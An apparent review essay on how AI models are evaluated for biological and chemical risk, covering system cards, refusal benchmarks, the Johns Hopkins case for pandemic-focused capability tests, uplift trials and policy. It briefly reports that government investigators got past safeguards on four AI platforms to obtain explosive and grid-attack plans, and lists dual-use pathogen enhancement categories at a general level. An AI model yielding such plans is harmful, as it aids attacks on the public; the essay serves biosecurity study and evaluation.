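OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains even less evidence specific to chemistry. OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in a combined biological and chemical category, but all the capability tests it lists for that category are biological. It prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe, and uses those results to judge the whole category. Skill at troubleshooting virology experiments is indirect evidence about whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, though focusing on biology may be a sensible use of limited testing time. OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts for testing refusals covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, but has no separate category for chemistry.

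Refusal testing in general has become more thorough. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index also measures whether models still answer harmless requests. This matters in chemistry because some of the drugs on the Drug Enforcement Administration's schedules are also prescription medicines, and a pharmacist would have little use for a model that refused every question about them. Current safeguards still fail in some areas. Gliha and Freeman's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) describes how US government investigators bypassed the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for building an explosive and attacking an electrical grid.

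## Which capabilities of biological AI should be tested first?

Boiko and MacKnight drew their 11 prompts for Coscientist from lists of known drugs and chemical weapons. MacKnight and Gomes have since argued for a different kind of test for biology, in two papers with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) sets out the argument. It appeared as a preprint in July 2024, and a revised version followed in *PLOS Computational Biology* in May 2025.

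They define a biological AI model as one trained on, or able to meaningfully manipulate, substantial amounts of biological data such as genetic or protein sequences. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, is an example. A high-consequence risk is a risk of large-scale harm to the public, above all a pandemic, or of a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. A capability of concern is something a model can do that could enable, speed up or simplify work leading to that kind of harm. The harm can be unintended, as in a laboratory accident.

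### Why start with pandemics?

Nobody can test every model for every way it might contribute to a biological accident or crime. In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues called that task "infeasibly large" and added that attempting it would mean losing too much scientific knowledge and public-health preparedness. By 2025 they called it only "a significant challenge". Even with the softer wording, testers have limited time and must choose what to test first.

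Pannu and colleagues would start with pandemics because a disease that spreads can go on causing harm long after the first infection. Toxins, and pathogens that don't pass from person to person, are "self-limited", meaning they may hurt many people, but only those exposed to the original source. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice instead gives more attention to accidents that are common but less severe.

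Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. To use invented numbers, if a toxin attack were 20 times as likely as an engineered pandemic, but the pandemic would kill 10,000 times as many people, the pandemic would still account for 500 times as much expected harm. Pannu and colleagues don't estimate either probability, but the gap in severity is so wide that their ranking would hold even if estimates of the probabilities were far off. By the same reasoning, the drugs and chemical weapons in the 2023 Coscientist test would be much lower priorities for testing.

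### Capabilities or lists of pathogens?

US scientists and officials have spent more than two decades working out which research on pathogens is the most dangerous. In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues took their categories from US policy on dual-use research. The categories cover work that makes an agent or toxin more harmful, disrupts immunity to it, makes it resistant to treatment or harder to detect, makes it more stable or transmissible, changes which hosts it infects, makes a population more susceptible to it, or recreates an extinct one.

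Under each heading, Pannu and colleagues gave examples of what AI might do. In 2025, they reported that only one example, concerning viruses that evade immunity, had been fully realised and scientifically validated. Researchers had explored another on computers, and several more were under development. The list is therefore mostly a forecast, which is reasonable for a testing plan but weak evidence that the danger already exists.

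Regulators have usually worked from lists of named pathogens instead. A list lets a laboratory tell at once whether a rule applies, and Pannu and colleagues would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export controls. But biotechnologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give another new traits, and no list can include an organism that doesn't exist yet. A list can also make people feel safer than they are. The 2023 Coscientist test had a similar weakness, because it covered only known substances, which a model is most likely to recognise.

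Capability tests are harder to write, though. Pannu and colleagues call their categories generic and leave it to governments and developers to turn them into standard tests. A model that reads and writes only genetic sequences can't answer a bank of questions as an LLM can, so it needs a computational task. As part of their safety testing, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, adapted an existing set of protein design benchmarks called ProteinGym.

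### Thresholds and safe proxies

Pannu and colleagues want developers to run these tests before releasing a model, because they can't recall one that people have already downloaded. The preprint describes an academic group that left some viral genomes out of its training data as a precaution. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained the open model on a viral dataset.

Developers should also decide in advance which results would be unacceptable and how they would respond. They could keep worrying data out of training, remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, restrict access to approved users or submit the model to a government review. Deciding early matters because a company that has just paid for a model has a strong incentive to find its results reassuring.

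Pannu and colleagues cite two early thresholds. Anthropic's was a 25% gain in accuracy on questions relevant to bioweapons, compared with using Google alone. OpenAI's "critical" level included a model that could, when connected to tools and equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological or chemical threat without human intervention. Pannu and colleagues propose no number of their own, and in the preprint they admitted that it is hard to say how much acceleration is too much. This is a serious gap, because a threshold can't trigger a response until someone defines it.

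Biological designs are also hard to test, because a good score on a computer doesn't prove that a new protein or genome works, and making a dangerous one to find out would risk an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same ability on something safe. A proxy has to resemble the real task closely enough for the result to carry over, and this is harder to establish for safer proxies. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent example, in which testers asked OpenAI's model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

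### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The preprint covers AI models in general, while the journal version focuses on biological ones. Its wording is also more cautious. Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI "will" let people do dual-use research faster and at lower cost, but in 2025 they wrote that it "may" do so.

They also removed a table of what 12 AI companies had disclosed about their biological testing by March 2024. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed methods and thresholds, and six had published nothing. The table would soon have been out of date, and it covered general AI companies because no academic developer of biological models had shared an approach to testing.

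The most useful change between the preprint and the journal version was a clearer order of priority. The preprint cited a May 2024 US policy in support of testing capabilities. That policy reserves its strictest oversight for "Category 2" research, which could increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic, whichever pathogen the work starts from. In the journal version, Pannu and colleagues recommend that governments and developers test the Category 2 capabilities first.

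### Language models, biological tools and robots together

Pannu and colleagues cite Coscientist as evidence that an LLM can plan work and pass it to an automated laboratory. They worry about someone combining such a system with a biological AI model. The biological model could produce a design, the LLM could help a less experienced person use it, and the laboratory could carry out the experiments. Each part might look acceptable when tested alone. Both versions report that no study had yet assessed such a combination.

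This concern is plausible, but Coscientist itself supports only one part of it, because its experiments involved no biological AI model or living organism.

Later systems have come closer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of biological tasks for AI agents, and *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that a laboratory robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence by following protocols that models had written for it. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the benchmark, reports that leading models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity.

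In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared the reagents and dealt with some equipment failures. The developers didn't measure how much the system would help a novice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, has since raised the same concern. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), it warns that agents and biological tools may together have abilities that separate tests would miss, and recommends testing them in combination.

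### The case that the evidence is missing

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published research and concluded that it did not support the popular fears. They examined four studies of whether LLMs help people plan biological attacks. The earliest reported a danger but did not compare LLMs with ordinary internet access. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, made that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit from LLMs. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not give enough detail to judge it. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies.

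Peppin and colleagues were equally unconvinced of the risk from biological AI models. These models still performed poorly on some of their intended tasks, good biological data was scarce and expensive, and nobody had documented a case of real-world misuse. Information and designs are also only early steps in an attack. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and would have to produce and release a working agent. The team therefore wants researchers to study the whole process instead of measuring a model's abilities in isolation.

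Pannu and colleagues had answered part of this five months earlier. In the preprint, they described the RAND and OpenAI studies as small and warned against using them to predict what later models could do. They also noted that experts with GPT-4 had scored higher on all five of OpenAI's measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. Their caution about null results is fair, but uncertainty about future models is not evidence of danger. Their better argument is that testing is useful whatever the result, because it would be valuable to know if nearly all biological models lacked these capabilities.

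The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Peppin and colleagues also want more attention on models built for biology, and they also found no experimental work on AI directing automated laboratories. They write that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible". Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, two of the companies that had published nothing about biological testing when Pannu and colleagues compiled their table. The two groups still disagree about how much a capability test can show without the rest of the chain. Using capability tests to choose which models to put through the slower and more expensive study would address most of both groups' concerns.

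### What the uplift studies found

Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift, which the 2023 Coscientist test had not done, and they reached very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a range of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some could use several leading LLMs and others only the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without LLMs on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The novices didn't get the best out of the models, which often did better alone.

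In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

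Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favoured the LLM group, which had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The difference in success rates was clearest in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.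 Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory work. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives this as the reason the trial was needed. It found that novices mostly could not, at least with the models of mid-2025.

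One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. This would support Peppin and colleagues' emphasis on the later links in the chain. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the LLM group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task and found that bad advice was also to blame. The task began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely on a computer.

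The original analysis counted 56 participants as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded (21%), which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. But according to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, which raises the success rate at the bench to as much as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, though they acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, the null result seems weaker evidence of a lasting barrier than it did in February.

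Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which also took part in the computer study, the reanalysis and *ABC-Bench*. Much of the newer evidence therefore comes from one organisation, just as much of the older evidence came from Gryphon Scientific. It would be more useful for a different group to repeat the laboratory trial with current models than to produce another set of benchmark scores.

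The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is the one attempt to connect uplift with actual risk. Forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the 2025 trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed opinion, but a threshold requires this kind of link. The trial's estimated uplift was 1.4, with an upper limit of 2.62, both well below five.

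All of this evidence concerns LLMs. Neither February study tested what people could do with a specialised biological AI model, so neither settles whether Pannu and colleagues were right to put those models first.

### Have governments and developers adopted capability tests?

US policy was moving towards such tests when the preprint appeared. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for standard evaluations of dangerous biological capabilities. It also required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. Peppin and colleagues criticised rules based on computing power, because a smaller model can outperform a larger one. The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025. Pannu and colleagues reported that neither the US nor the UK had released standard biosecurity tests as of May 2025. The European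 Union's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research, including many of those that most concerned Pannu and colleagues.

The UK has gone furthest in practice. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for chemical and biological risks and, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), shares the findings with leading AI companies and allied governments. This is close to the private exchange of results that Pannu and colleagues recommended, though outsiders can't check results shared privately. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND, assesses tools by their capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technical maturity.

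Developers of biological models have promised more safety testing than they have done. More than 100 people, including two who co-wrote the Johns Hopkins papers, signed the Responsible AI × Biodesign commitments, which include testing models for safety and security concerns before release. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black cite a finding that developers ran such tests for fewer than 2.5% of model releases. Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 were among those tested.

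A developer who tests a model and decides to restrict it may have less control than Pannu and colleagues assumed. *ReproBAIT* (2026) found that coding agents could rebuild some functions of biological AI tools from published descriptions, so withholding a tool's code is not enough to control who can use its capabilities.
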